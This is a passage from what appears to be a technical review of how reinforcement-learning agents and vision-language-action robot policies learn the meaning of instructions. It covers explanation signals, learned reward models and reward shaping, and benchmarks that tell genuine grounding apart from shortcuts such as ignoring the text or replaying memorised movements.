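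A program wrote two kinds of sentence for the agents. One described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent. The other came after the agent made a choice and gave the features that made it right or wrong. A small LSTM attached to the agent's memory learned to produce these sentences, so its prediction errors also adjusted the memory that the policy used. Agents trained with both kinds of sentence solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a 2D and a 3D world. Agents trained without them learned only part of the task in the 2D world and stayed near chance in the 3D world.

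The most relevant experiment made the reward deliberately ambiguous. In every training room, the target had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn full reward by following any of the three. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while a fourth had no unique feature. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose the object with the unique colour. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose the object unique in that feature more than 85% of the time.

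The reward was identical in every condition, so the difference in which feature the agents used must have come from the explanations. This is the clearest evidence that another signal can determine what reward leaves undetermined, although it rests on three training runs per condition. The policy usually used the feature named in the explanations, though nothing forced it to.

It also mattered that the words in the explanations were themselves unambiguous. The target was always unique in colour, shape and texture, but particular colours, shapes and textures occurred in different combinations across episodes, so an agent could work out what "striped" referred to. If striped things had always been red, an explanation that mentioned stripes would have been as ambiguous as the reward.

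More information did not help unless it was relevant. In the flat world, every agent in the main comparison also learned to reconstruct its camera image, which contains far more detail than a sentence. The agents without explanations still fixated on colour and position. Sentences about some other room did not help. Neither did giving agents the explanations as input instead of training them to predict the explanations, probably because a network can easily ignore an input.

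Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching the properties by reward. They gave the agent a word such as "blue" and rewarded it for choosing a matching object, a simple form of language-conditioned reinforcement learning. This helped the agent learn the odd-one-out task less than explanations did. However, the experiment compared two ways to prepare for another task and did not test which agent understood "blue" better.

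In a final experiment, the agents had to discover which feature mattered. Each episode had three practice trials, in which the agent could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and then a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Agents given explanations learned to test the features and use the result, while agents without them again failed to learn the task.

### Learning the reward from finished tasks

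Everything so far assumes that somebody can write a program to compute the reward. Writing that program is easy for "find the red ball" but harder for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", because the program must recognise every such shape in any position and orientation. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, replaced the program with a second network that learns from examples of finished tasks, a method they call AGILE.

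The reward model, D(s, l), estimates the probability that state *s* completes instruction *l*. It trains alongside the policy in a loop:

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts, and the states it reaches go into a buffer.
2. The reward model learns to give high values to the example states and low values to the states in the buffer.
3. The policy earns 1 in any state where D is above 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.

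The loss for the reward model is

L = −E[ log D(s, l) ] over examples − E[ log(1 − D(s, l)) ] over the agent's states

A good policy often finishes the task, and this loss then treats its successes as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by D and discarded the top 75% before training the reward model. When they discarded fewer, learning started faster but later got worse.

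In a grid world of coloured blocks, AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time on 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. An agent trained with the true reward and the reward-prediction task reached 99.9%, so the learned reward was almost as good as a programmed one. AGILE needed many examples, though. With 8,000 it succeeded only 60% of the time, and its best results took more than 100,000.

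The agent also did as well on a held-out 10% of instructions as on the rest. However, its networks consisted of one module per word, arranged according to the grammar of a formal language, so the ability to combine words was partly built in. A version with an ordinary LSTM reached 97.5% when trained on all the instructions.

Training the reward model on the policy's own states can correct some misreadings of instructions. Suppose the reward model accepts any circle above a blue square. If the policy puts a green circle there when told to use a red one, that state goes into the buffer and the model can learn to reject it. But if the world contains no green circles, that state never occurs and the model doesn't get the correction. The 75% rule may also keep the model from correcting its most confident mistakes, because it discards the states that the model rates most highly.

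Separating the goal from the behaviour helps when the world changes. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, which ruled out some familiar solutions, and success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. After they froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the changed world, success rose to 69.3%. The reward model could still be used to identify a finished task even though the old way of finishing it no longer worked.

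The researchers programmed no reward for a second task, in which the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. People judged 200 of its attempts. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks but 24% with eight, when blocks of another colour got in the way. The failures seemed to come mostly from trouble moving blocks, since the agent tended to work towards the right shape before getting stuck.

### Rewards and policies in unfamiliar houses

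Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue in *From Language to Goals* that a learned reward should transfer to new places better than a learned policy. The reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, but a policy has to produce the route to the bowl, which differs from house to house.

They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. It assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to take a path τ the more reward it earns, with p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)). The update to the reward's weights is

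∇ = Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_r(s, a)) ∇r(o, a, l)

where ρ_demo measures how often the demonstrations include an action in a state, and ρ_r how often the best behaviour under the current reward does. The update raises the reward for whatever the demonstrators did more often than the current reward predicts, and lowers it for whatever they did less often.

The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses, with template instructions to go somewhere or move an object. Every object in the images the agent saw was labeled with its category, so the agent did not have to learn what a cup looks like from raw pixels. The table shows success rates.

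| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloned from optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward learned from true reward values | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, the reward learned from demonstrations kept over half of its training success rate, whereas the cloned policy kept about a fifth. But the cloned policy had to act in a new house straight away, while the learned rewards in the last two rows were paired with a planner that knew the house's exact layout and computed the best route. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, or to 14.9% with extra guidance that also required knowing the layout.

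Poor exploration explains much of this drop, since even the reward learned from true values led to only 9.2% without the guidance. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a learned reward can identify the goal in a new house, though an agent may still be unable to reach it. It does not show how a policy trained on reward would have compared, because the only policy in the comparison learned by imitation.

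More recently, learned rewards have also come from pretrained models that score the agent's attempts, as Gemini did for the SIMA Team. This avoids collecting examples for every instruction.

### Rewards for half-finished tasks

When the task was to move an object, the reward functions that Fu and colleagues learned often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination even if it never put the object down. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that rewarding such partial matches is a general weakness of language reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward when its behaviour seems to fit a written instruction.

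A shaping model compresses an instruction into one number. "Cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object, and a model that measures similarity will tend to give some reward for doing something else to a tree. In theory, suitably designed shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But Huang and colleagues derive an expression for the policy's update in which the pull towards success is proportional to the difference between the return from full success and the return from partial matches, so rewarding partial matches more weakens that pull.

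The researchers tested the argument in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, using advice from game forums as instructions. The basic agent used PPO with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They then added to it either a trained reward model or simulated ones that made specific kinds of mistakes. In the table, the learning score is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often.

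| Added language reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches too, at half reward | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

When rewards could come in any order, the agent kept following the last sentence of the advice, which told it to walk to the door, but it had not fetched the key to open it. Even perfect matching improved little on the exploration bonus, and the difference between 0.608 and 0.550 is within the uncertainty. Language rewards helped an agent without the bonus, which otherwise failed in all three rooms.

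AGILE also gave many false rewards early in training, and Bahdanau and colleagues think these helped by making early learning easier. The two findings are compatible. AGILE's reward model kept training on the agent's latest states, so most of its false rewards disappeared, whereas the simulated models in *Montezuma's Revenge* made the same mistakes throughout.

Huang and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned to win, and did not test whether they understood new instructions. Their result still suggests that agents can learn the wrong meaning from a reward model. If the model rewards an agent for walking to the door when the instruction was to fetch the key first, the policy learns from that misinterpretation. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself is wrong, but the outcome is similar.

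### Instructions that a program takes apart

Structure can also limit what an agent has to learn. In the grid worlds where León and colleagues studied negation, the instructions came in a temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that unfold in order. For example,

(grass ~) ; grass ; (workbench ∪ toolshed)

means "get something other than grass, then get grass, then use the workbench or the toolshed". A program splits this formula into single steps, passes the current step to a neural network, rewards the network when it completes the step, and moves on to the next. The network has to learn only short tasks such as "grass ~". The program handles their order, so success on longer instructions does not show that the network learned what "then" means.

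The network still has to interpret each step, and the design of its image filters affected how well it did so. León and colleagues call a network strongly aligned with a grid world when its filters fit the size of the tiles and its output has one cell for each tile, and weakly aligned when only the filters fit. The table gives each network's average reward with new negated instructions, first when the instructions were accurate and then when they were deceptive. An agent that follows the instructions should earn much more reward when they are accurate.

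| World and network | 6 training objects | 20 training objects |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting world, standard Atari network (not aligned) | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.97 |
| Crafting world, ResNet (weakly aligned) | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
| Crafting world, strongly aligned network | 2.20 / 0.44 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| MiniGrid, standard Atari network (weakly aligned) | 2.83 / 0.44 | 2.77 / 0.34 |
| MiniGrid, ResNet (not aligned) | 3.02 / 2.97 | 5.05 / 0.20 |
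| MiniGrid, strongly aligned network | 2.01 / 0.41 | 5.03 / 0.16 |

The Atari network ignored the instructions in the crafting world but followed them in MiniGrid. León and colleagues attribute this to the network's filters, which fit MiniGrid's tiles. But the crafting world draws instructions into the image, while MiniGrid supplies them separately, which could also explain some of the difference.

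Agents generalised somewhat even when their strongly aligned filters had random, untrained weights. With 20 objects in the crafting world, an agent with such filters averaged 2.25 on accurate negated instructions and 0.94 on deceptive ones, a better separation than the trained Atari network achieved. A companion paper, *Agent, Do You See It Now?* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2022), concludes that choosing filters to suit the environment may matter more than training generic ones.

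The advantage carried over to full formulas. In the crafting world, after training on 20 objects, the strongly aligned agent averaged a reward of 7.45 on five long instructions, compared with 2.99 for the Atari agent. The Atari agent finished in fewer steps, which would be expected if it was collecting whatever was nearest. But real camera images have no tiles, so a designer cannot choose filters for a robot in the same way.

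### Concepts that hide an object's identity

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, combined structure with extra training objectives to stop the agent from relying on the roles that game characters had in training. They worked with Messenger, the game in which a manual identifies the enemy, and a similar game, Read to Fight Monsters.

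Their network uses several layers of attention to turn each character and the manual into a short code, which they call a concept. The policy acts on these codes instead of on the characters themselves. The training loss is, in outline,

L = L_reward + α₁ I(c; e) + α₂ I(c; t)

where *c* is the concept, *e* the character and *t* the text, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. The first penalty discourages codes that give away which character it is. The second discourages codes that carry more of the text than the task needs. Because reward still shapes the codes, they have to keep what matters for winning, such as "enemy".

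The researchers compared their agent with EMMA, the earlier agent that learned to match characters to descriptions. The table gives win rates on Messenger's three levels, where new games assign the characters unfamiliar roles.

| Level | EMMA, training games | Concept agent, training games | EMMA, new games | Concept agent, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch or deliver a message | 98% | 98% | 85% | 88% |
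| Fetch and deliver | 96% | 98% | 45% | 76% |
| With decoys and irrelevant text | 19% | 43% | 10% | 32% |

The second level is the most informative. Both agents had nearly mastered the training games, so the 31-point gap in new games reflects what they had learned. The third level is harder to interpret because the concept agent was also much better at the training games. Without the two penalties, the same network did about as well as earlier methods, so the penalties account for most of the improvement.

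In Read to Fight Monsters, the codes formed four clusters that corresponded to target monsters, decoy monsters, useful tools and useless tools, although nobody had labelled these categories. An agent that had learned the basic game won 86% of games in the hardest version after 30 million further steps, compared with 40% for the earlier model after 50 million.

The penalty that hides identity helps in these games because a character's name and appearance are unrelated to its role. It could do harm with an instruction like "find the red ball", which identifies the object by its appearance. A designer who adds such a penalty is building in an assumption about which information is irrelevant, and that assumption has to be right for the task.

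### Could more varied experience replace these aids?

Researchers who think reward is enough can accept most of these results and reply that the aids make up for a lack of experience. Hill and colleagues' agent, for example, learned words without prediction tasks. Lampinen and colleagues themselves say that explanations may be unnecessary and that agents could learn most of their tasks with enough data.

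The results on negation offer some direct evidence that more varied training can make up for unsuitable filters. In MiniGrid, the ResNet ignored negated instructions after training on six objects, but with 20 it did as well as the strongly aligned network. In the crafting world, however, the Atari network ignored instructions just as completely with 20 objects as with six. The experiment cannot rule out that 20 was still too few.

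A similar reply applies to the explanations. A programmer who can generate the sentence "this one has a unique texture" could also generate rooms in which only the object with the unique texture earns reward. In a simulator, generating the rooms may be just as easy. But for a robot in a kitchen, a person can say why a choice was wrong much more quickly than they can arrange hundreds of new scenes. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure how many extra episodes would have had the same effect as their explanations.

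More experience also doesn't correct a mistaken reward. If a learned reward gives the agent credit for carrying a cup to the bathroom without putting it down, practising in a thousand new houses will strengthen that habit. The argument for variety depends on the reward being correct in every new room, and providing such a reward for instructions that are hard to program is the problem AGILE was designed to solve.

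## Which tests tell a learned concept from a shortcut

Regardless of the training signal, researchers have to work out from an agent's behaviour whether it learned what "red ball" means or learned to respond to something that usually appeared with red balls. A test can separate these two explanations only if they predict different behaviour, and several popular tests don't meet this requirement.

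The two most important shortcuts to rule out are language-blind policies and lookup policies. A language-blind policy acts on the scene alone. A lookup policy uses the instruction to select a familiar movement, without linking the words to anything in view. An agent may also use only part of the instruction, or understand all of it but lack the motor skill to carry it out.

Most recent tests involve vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. Almost all of these models learned by imitation, so the results show what the tests can detect but not what agents learn from reward. The two exceptions below had other training before they received any reward.

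### Whether the correct action changes

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, sort tests by whether they change the action that success requires. Suppose a test replaces scene *s* and instruction *l* with *s*′ and *l*′, and let *a*\* be the required action. Then

Δₐ = 1 if *a*\*(*s*′, *l*′) ≠ *a*\*(*s*, *l*), and 0 otherwise

Rewording the instruction or changing the tablecloth leaves the old action correct (Δₐ = 0), which the researchers call a nuisance change. Swapping two objects or asking for a different one means the old action is no longer correct (Δₐ = 1), which is a counterfactual change. An agent that repeats what it did in training can pass every nuisance test.

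They also define the lookup policy. It finds the training instruction most similar to the current one,

k(*l*) = arg minⱼ d( f(*l*), f(*l*ⱼ) )

where f turns an instruction into a code and d measures the distance between codes. It then carries out the movement that went with that training instruction. If the objects swap places, k(*l*) stays the same while the correct movement changes, so the lookup policy fails. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 and a similar model, GR00T-N1.7, on four groups of tasks. Within each group, both models did worse on every counterfactual test than on any nuisance test.

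How a robot fails also matters. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 of π0.5's attempts on specially built tests. In 69% it carried out a familiar behaviour, in 27% it followed the changed request or came close, and in only 4% was its movement incoherent. The share of familiar behaviour rises to 87% when the two tests in which it could still be correct are excluded. In most of these failures, therefore, the robot competently carried out the wrong task, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

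### Held-out combinations

An agent that finds a blue key after training on blue balls and red keys cannot have memorised the whole phrase, but it may have used only one of the words if the room contained no other key or no other blue object. *ReaSCAN* (2021) points out this flaw in gSCAN, an earlier benchmark for following commands in a grid world. One of gSCAN's tests held back yellow squares but did not ensure that an agent needed both "yellow" and "square" to identify the target. The commands were also so simple that an agent could in principle treat them as unordered sets of words, so passing showed little about whether it had learned grammar.

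A model may succeed on many new combinations even when the words in its instructions are meaningless. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, tested simulated robot arms on instructions that mixed words with pictures of objects. One of their best models succeeded on 81.8% of new combinations. When they replaced the words with random ones, it still succeeded on 54.5%, which is above chance. The model could probably infer much of the task from the pictures, which stayed in place.

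*RoboFollow* avoids much of this problem by training robots in scenes that each allow several tasks. It also scores the robot's choice of object or action separately from how well it carries out the movement. In scenes about colour, size and shape, π0.5 chose correctly 100% of the time on familiar tasks and 77.5% after objects changed places. When the layout stayed familiar but the instruction recombined familiar words, its score fell to 32.4%, compared with 23.1% for the same kind of policy given an empty instruction. Poor movement cannot explain this drop, because the score measures choices and the tests require only movements from the training data.

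### Why robustness to paraphrase can be a bad sign

A policy that ignores the instruction passes every paraphrase test. If π(*a* | *o*, *l*) is the same for every *l*, neither rewording the instruction nor replacing it with unrelated text can change the robot's behaviour or its success rate.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing seven things one at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. Rewording caused the second-smallest average drop in success rate. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with new wording, but to 59.7% with a new camera angle and 37.2% when the arm started in a different position.

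Fei and colleagues considered whether the models coped with reworded instructions by understanding them, matching a few keywords or ignoring the text. Keyword matching seemed unlikely, because some rewordings replaced object names with descriptions and hardly lowered the scores. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved picking out an object. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero. The model had seemed robust to rewording largely because it wasn't using the instruction.

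Rewording the instructions lowered the models' scores by 25 points on average. A policy that ignored text entirely would have lost nothing, so the paper's conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely goes too far.

One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, was also trained with reinforcement learning. Its score fell from 97.5% to 80.1% on reworded instructions, much like OpenVLA-OFT's. For the same reason as before, that score cannot show whether reward had taught it what instructions mean.

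Failing a paraphrase test is ambiguous too, because an agent with no pretraining can use "red" correctly and still fail on "crimson." The result also depends on which words are replaced. The reward-trained Flan-T5 handled new names for objects but not new names for its commands.

### Unseen objects and invented words

Tests with unseen objects check whether an agent can apply what it learned to things that look unfamiliar. An agent that knows the name of every object in the room but one can sometimes pass by elimination, matching the unfamiliar name to the unfamiliar object. Putting two unfamiliar objects in the room prevents this. An agent may also fail because of poor vision rather than a missing concept. Parekh and colleagues found that a model that divided its images into patches scored 62.0% on new combinations and 44.9% on new objects, while one that received each object separately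 scored 78.8% and 72.3%.

Testing with invented words rules out the possibility that a model learned their meanings from pretraining text. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) describes such a test for vision-language models. The model is given a picture of a novel object captioned with a nonsense word, along with four similar-looking pictures with other captions. It then has to caption an altered version of the first object. Varying how much the object is altered shows how far the model extends the word.

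Such a test often measures which meaning a model prefers, not whether the model is right. Hill and colleagues' agent took "dax" to mean black things, which was not a mistake, because "black" fitted its training as well as "pencil" did. An agent can also handle an invented name without learning anything about the object, as Flan-T5 could with the "faze dax".

### Taking the instruction away

Researchers can remove instructions before training or only at test time, and the two experiments answer different questions.

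*LangForce* removed the instructions before training. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the model trained without them scored 44.6%, against 47.8% for the model trained with them. *LangForce* treats this small gap as evidence that standard models ignore language. The result more directly shows that an agent can do about as well on this benchmark without language, but the model trained with instructions may still have used them.

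Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead took policies trained with instructions and removed the text at test time. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a small policy that cannot process text and gets a learned code, much like a task number, in place of each instruction. The table shows success rates on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. All the ordinary policies in the table score at least 85% on every group when given normal instructions.

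| LIBERO tasks | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, text removed at test | π0, text removed at test | π0.5, text removed at test | Small policy with task codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% | 99.0% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% | 100.0% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% | 92.4% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% | 98.8% |

In the first three groups, each training scene goes with one task, so a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. The bound in *APT* implies that language can add almost nothing under these conditions. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, and no policy does well on them without some substitute for the instruction.

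A collapse on the Goal tasks rules out a policy that ignores language, but it does not show that the policy understands the words, because the small policy scores 98.8% there with only codes. Jiang and colleagues note that a high-scoring policy may still be capable, just as someone may drive well even if others passed the same driving test by memorising the answers.

Another experiment suggests that real policies use the text partly as a label. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the nouns in the Goal instructions with random ones. π0.5 still completed the original task 81.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% when an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction. Since the scene was always the same, the remaining words must have identified the task.

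A large drop is hard to interpret because blank text is unfamiliar to the model. Parekh and colleagues found that one of their models succeeded on 56.7% of the easiest tasks when random words replaced the real ones, but on 36.3% when they masked the words. Neither version contained any useful wording, so some of the drop with masked words must have come from the unfamiliar input. π0's low scores in the table may have a similar cause.

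Some researchers test whether an agent still acts after its instructions are removed. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through episodes in text-based worlds and told the models that they could ask for clarification. In a household world, GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses, and in 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step.

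An agent that acts without an instruction may still follow a real one. The robot policy in *InstructMove* (2026) used language to choose where to reach, but not reliably to decide whether to reach. It could move to a new target when an instruction named one, yet it often grasped something when the instruction named no valid target.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

A more direct test is to keep the scene fixed and instruct the robot to do a different task that is possible there. A policy that ignores the instruction will do the same thing as before.

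Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks, from LIBERO's scenes. They measured how often the gripper touched the requested object, which they call the grounding rate, and how often it touched the object from the original task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the original one in 65.6%. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 4.7% and 83.6%.

The researchers then removed the original tasks' objects from one group of scenes. Averaged over three policies, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could evidently do many of the requested tasks but had been drawn to the familiar object instead. Part of the gain may be luck, however, because there are fewer ways to go wrong in a scene with fewer objects.

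When Fang and colleagues changed the instructions, π0 still touched the original object in 63.0% of trials. The collapse in its success when they removed the instructions therefore may not mean that it relied heavily on them.

The benchmark includes objects that were absent from the policies' LIBERO training data. In these trials, π0.5 touched the requested object 20.7% of the time and the original one 74.0% of the time. Poor recognition of new objects could explain why it failed to find the target, but would not by itself explain why it touched the familiar object so often.

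Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, separate the failures by which part of the instruction changes. They ran π0.5 20 times on each task.

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
| Which object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| The description that picks out one of several similar objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

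In a scene with *k* equally frequent tasks, a language-blind policy can average at most 1/*k* success over all the tasks. A policy that always does the original task scores 100% on that one and 0% on the others. π0.5 behaved this way when the destination changed. Success with changed objects ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. Hou and Zhao suggest that the policy did better when a new instruction resembled a training one, as a lookup policy would.

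A counterfactual test loses its value once its instructions enter the training data. After Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one changed task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. They attribute the gain to memorisation.

The same agent can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained a single robot policy on two kinds of scene. The policy obeyed the instruction in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but it obeyed a changed instruction in 0% of trials where the layout had always identified the task. A good result in ambiguous scenes is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in scenes that have only ever had one task.

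Evidence from inside the network cannot replace these behavioural tests, because a policy can encode which object was requested and still usually go for another. Jiang, Cao and their co-authors changed the object named in the instruction and found that a simple classifier could identify the new target from the policies' internal codes with high accuracy. Yet in simulation π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. Results for two policies on real robots were similar.

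The closest evidence on reward comes from text agents. Liu and colleagues replaced tasks partway through an episode and checked that the next action from the original recording was wrong for the new task. Most of their models learned by imitation, and these generally repeated the old action more often as training went on. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, by reinforcement learning, and it repeated the old action more often after that training. However, we can't tell from one model in text worlds how an agent trained only on reward would behave.

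### Crossing an instruction with a cue

Changing the instruction shows that something in the scene controls the robot, but not what. A crossed test can identify a particular cue. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, give these tests a formal basis. They divide the situation into four variables:

- T is the task that the instruction specifies.
- U is the visual information needed to carry out the task, such as where the bowl is.
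- Z is an irrelevant visual cue, such as the camera angle.
- A is the correct action.

The camera image contains both U and the cue Z. A shortcut becomes possible when Z carries information about the task T in training, written I_train(T; Z) > 0. The agent is meant to learn the policy π(A | U, T), but it may instead learn the shortcut policy π(A | U, Z), which uses the cue in place of the instruction.

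With two tasks and two cues, training includes only the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), and the test uses the crossed pairs (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with that cue in training. In the main experiment, the tasks involved bowls in different positions, and the cue was the camera angle. A trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position.

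The researchers trained several policies on the same demonstrations, with the largest difference in camera angle they used. They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Crossed success after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 (older vision-language model) | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |
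| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA and π0 both failed most crossed trials. π0 went for the wrong bowl position almost every time, while SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's failures look more like incompetence in an unfamiliar situation than reliance on a shortcut. The differences between policies also show that the data alone do not determine whether a shortcut forms.

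#### Predicting the shortcut without running the robot

Gerigk and colleagues also devised a measure called the action margin, which needs no trials. For a crossed pair *x*, let h(*x*) be the code in the part of the network that produces actions. Let c_task be the average code for the training pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the training pair with the same cue. The action margin is

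m(*x*) = ( ‖h(*x*) − c_task‖ − ‖h(*x*) − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the code is closer to the pair that shares the cue. If h(*x*) is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and those two points are 4 units apart, the margin is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the policy will probably follow the cue.

The researchers computed average margins for 21 combinations of policy and camera difference and compared them with the shortcut rates. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.83 (1 means perfect agreement), so the margin is good at ranking policies by their risk. But the calculation uses crossed inputs, which means someone has to suspect the cue first.

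To find where the shortcut enters, the researchers used attention knockout. At one layer at a time, they stopped the action part of the network from reading one kind of input, such as the image or the instruction, and measured

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

A positive value means the blocked input had been pushing the policy towards the cue. In the three policies examined, visual information pushed towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pulled the code back towards the requested task in later layers. In policies prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

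#### Making the cue unreliable

Task scrubbing adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image codes. The training loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce this error, but the algorithm reverses the signal before it reaches the visual part of the network, which therefore learns to increase it. As each side adapts to the other, the image codes keep changing. The instruction remains a stable guide to the task, so the policy learns to rely on it.

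Scrubbing does not erase the cue. Classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image codes, which is another reason to test what controls an agent's actions as well as what information it holds.

In a real-robot experiment, a purple cup and a blue towel always appeared when the task was to place the cup on the left, and a green cup and a plain background when it was to place the cup on the right. In trials where these cues conflicted with the instruction, SmolVLA-V1 always followed the cues without scrubbing and always followed the instruction with it. However, the researchers trained only one copy for each condition.

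The method failed in one of π0.5's three simulated runs, and π0.5's success on familiar pairs fell from 66% to 45%. All the experiments had only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly based on success on crossed pairs, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for cues that nobody has identified in advance.

Directly penalising attention to the image gave language over 90% of the influence on the action codes, by the researchers' measure. π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials, so greater influence from language does not guarantee that the robot follows the instruction.

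### When the instruction triggers a memorised movement

A robot can respond strongly to the instruction and still miss the object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction shortcut, in effect a lookup policy, in which an object's name makes the arm move to where that object stood in training.

Moving the object isn't enough to identify this fault, because a policy that ignores language may also return to the object's old position. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two tests and recorded where the gripper first closed.

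| Test | Language-blind policy | Lookup policy | Policy that finds the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction, object moved | object's old place | object's old place | object's new place |
| Same scene, another object requested | original target's place | requested object's usual place | requested object's current place |

They ran these tests on six policies. When the object moved, five almost always returned to the old place, and π0.5 reached the object in only 42 of 200 trials. In the second test, OpenVLA-OFT and two others followed the scene. π0 and a variant of it went to the requested object's usual place, even though the object was now elsewhere, and π0.5 usually did the same.

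That result for π0.5 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that it mostly went for the original target. But the two groups used different scenes and measured different things, and π0.5 may well have both faults, with the scene determining which one appears.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. The instruction can reach the action part of the network by two routes. The grounding route passes information from the words into the image codes, which the action part then reads. On the direct route, the action part reads the words themselves. Under a stricter count that excluded possible lucky reaches, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the grounding route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The network could locate the object to some extent, but the direct route often overrode that information.

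With the direct route blocked, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests could not have revealed the conflict.

The researchers used this finding to correct the robot's movements without retraining it. If *v* is the movement that the network proposes, v_g the grounding route's contribution and v_d the direct route's, the robot instead follows

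ṽ = *v* + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1. In a larger set of tests with moved objects, this raised reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Fang and colleagues had proposed strengthening the effect of the whole instruction, but that can make an instruction shortcut worse. For a moved can of alphabet soup, it reduced π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

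π0 and π0.5 fail in similar ways but for different reasons. π0 never reached a moved object when either route was blocked, and its attention did not follow the object's name to the new position. Only π0.5 seems to have kept a usable link between the name and the object.

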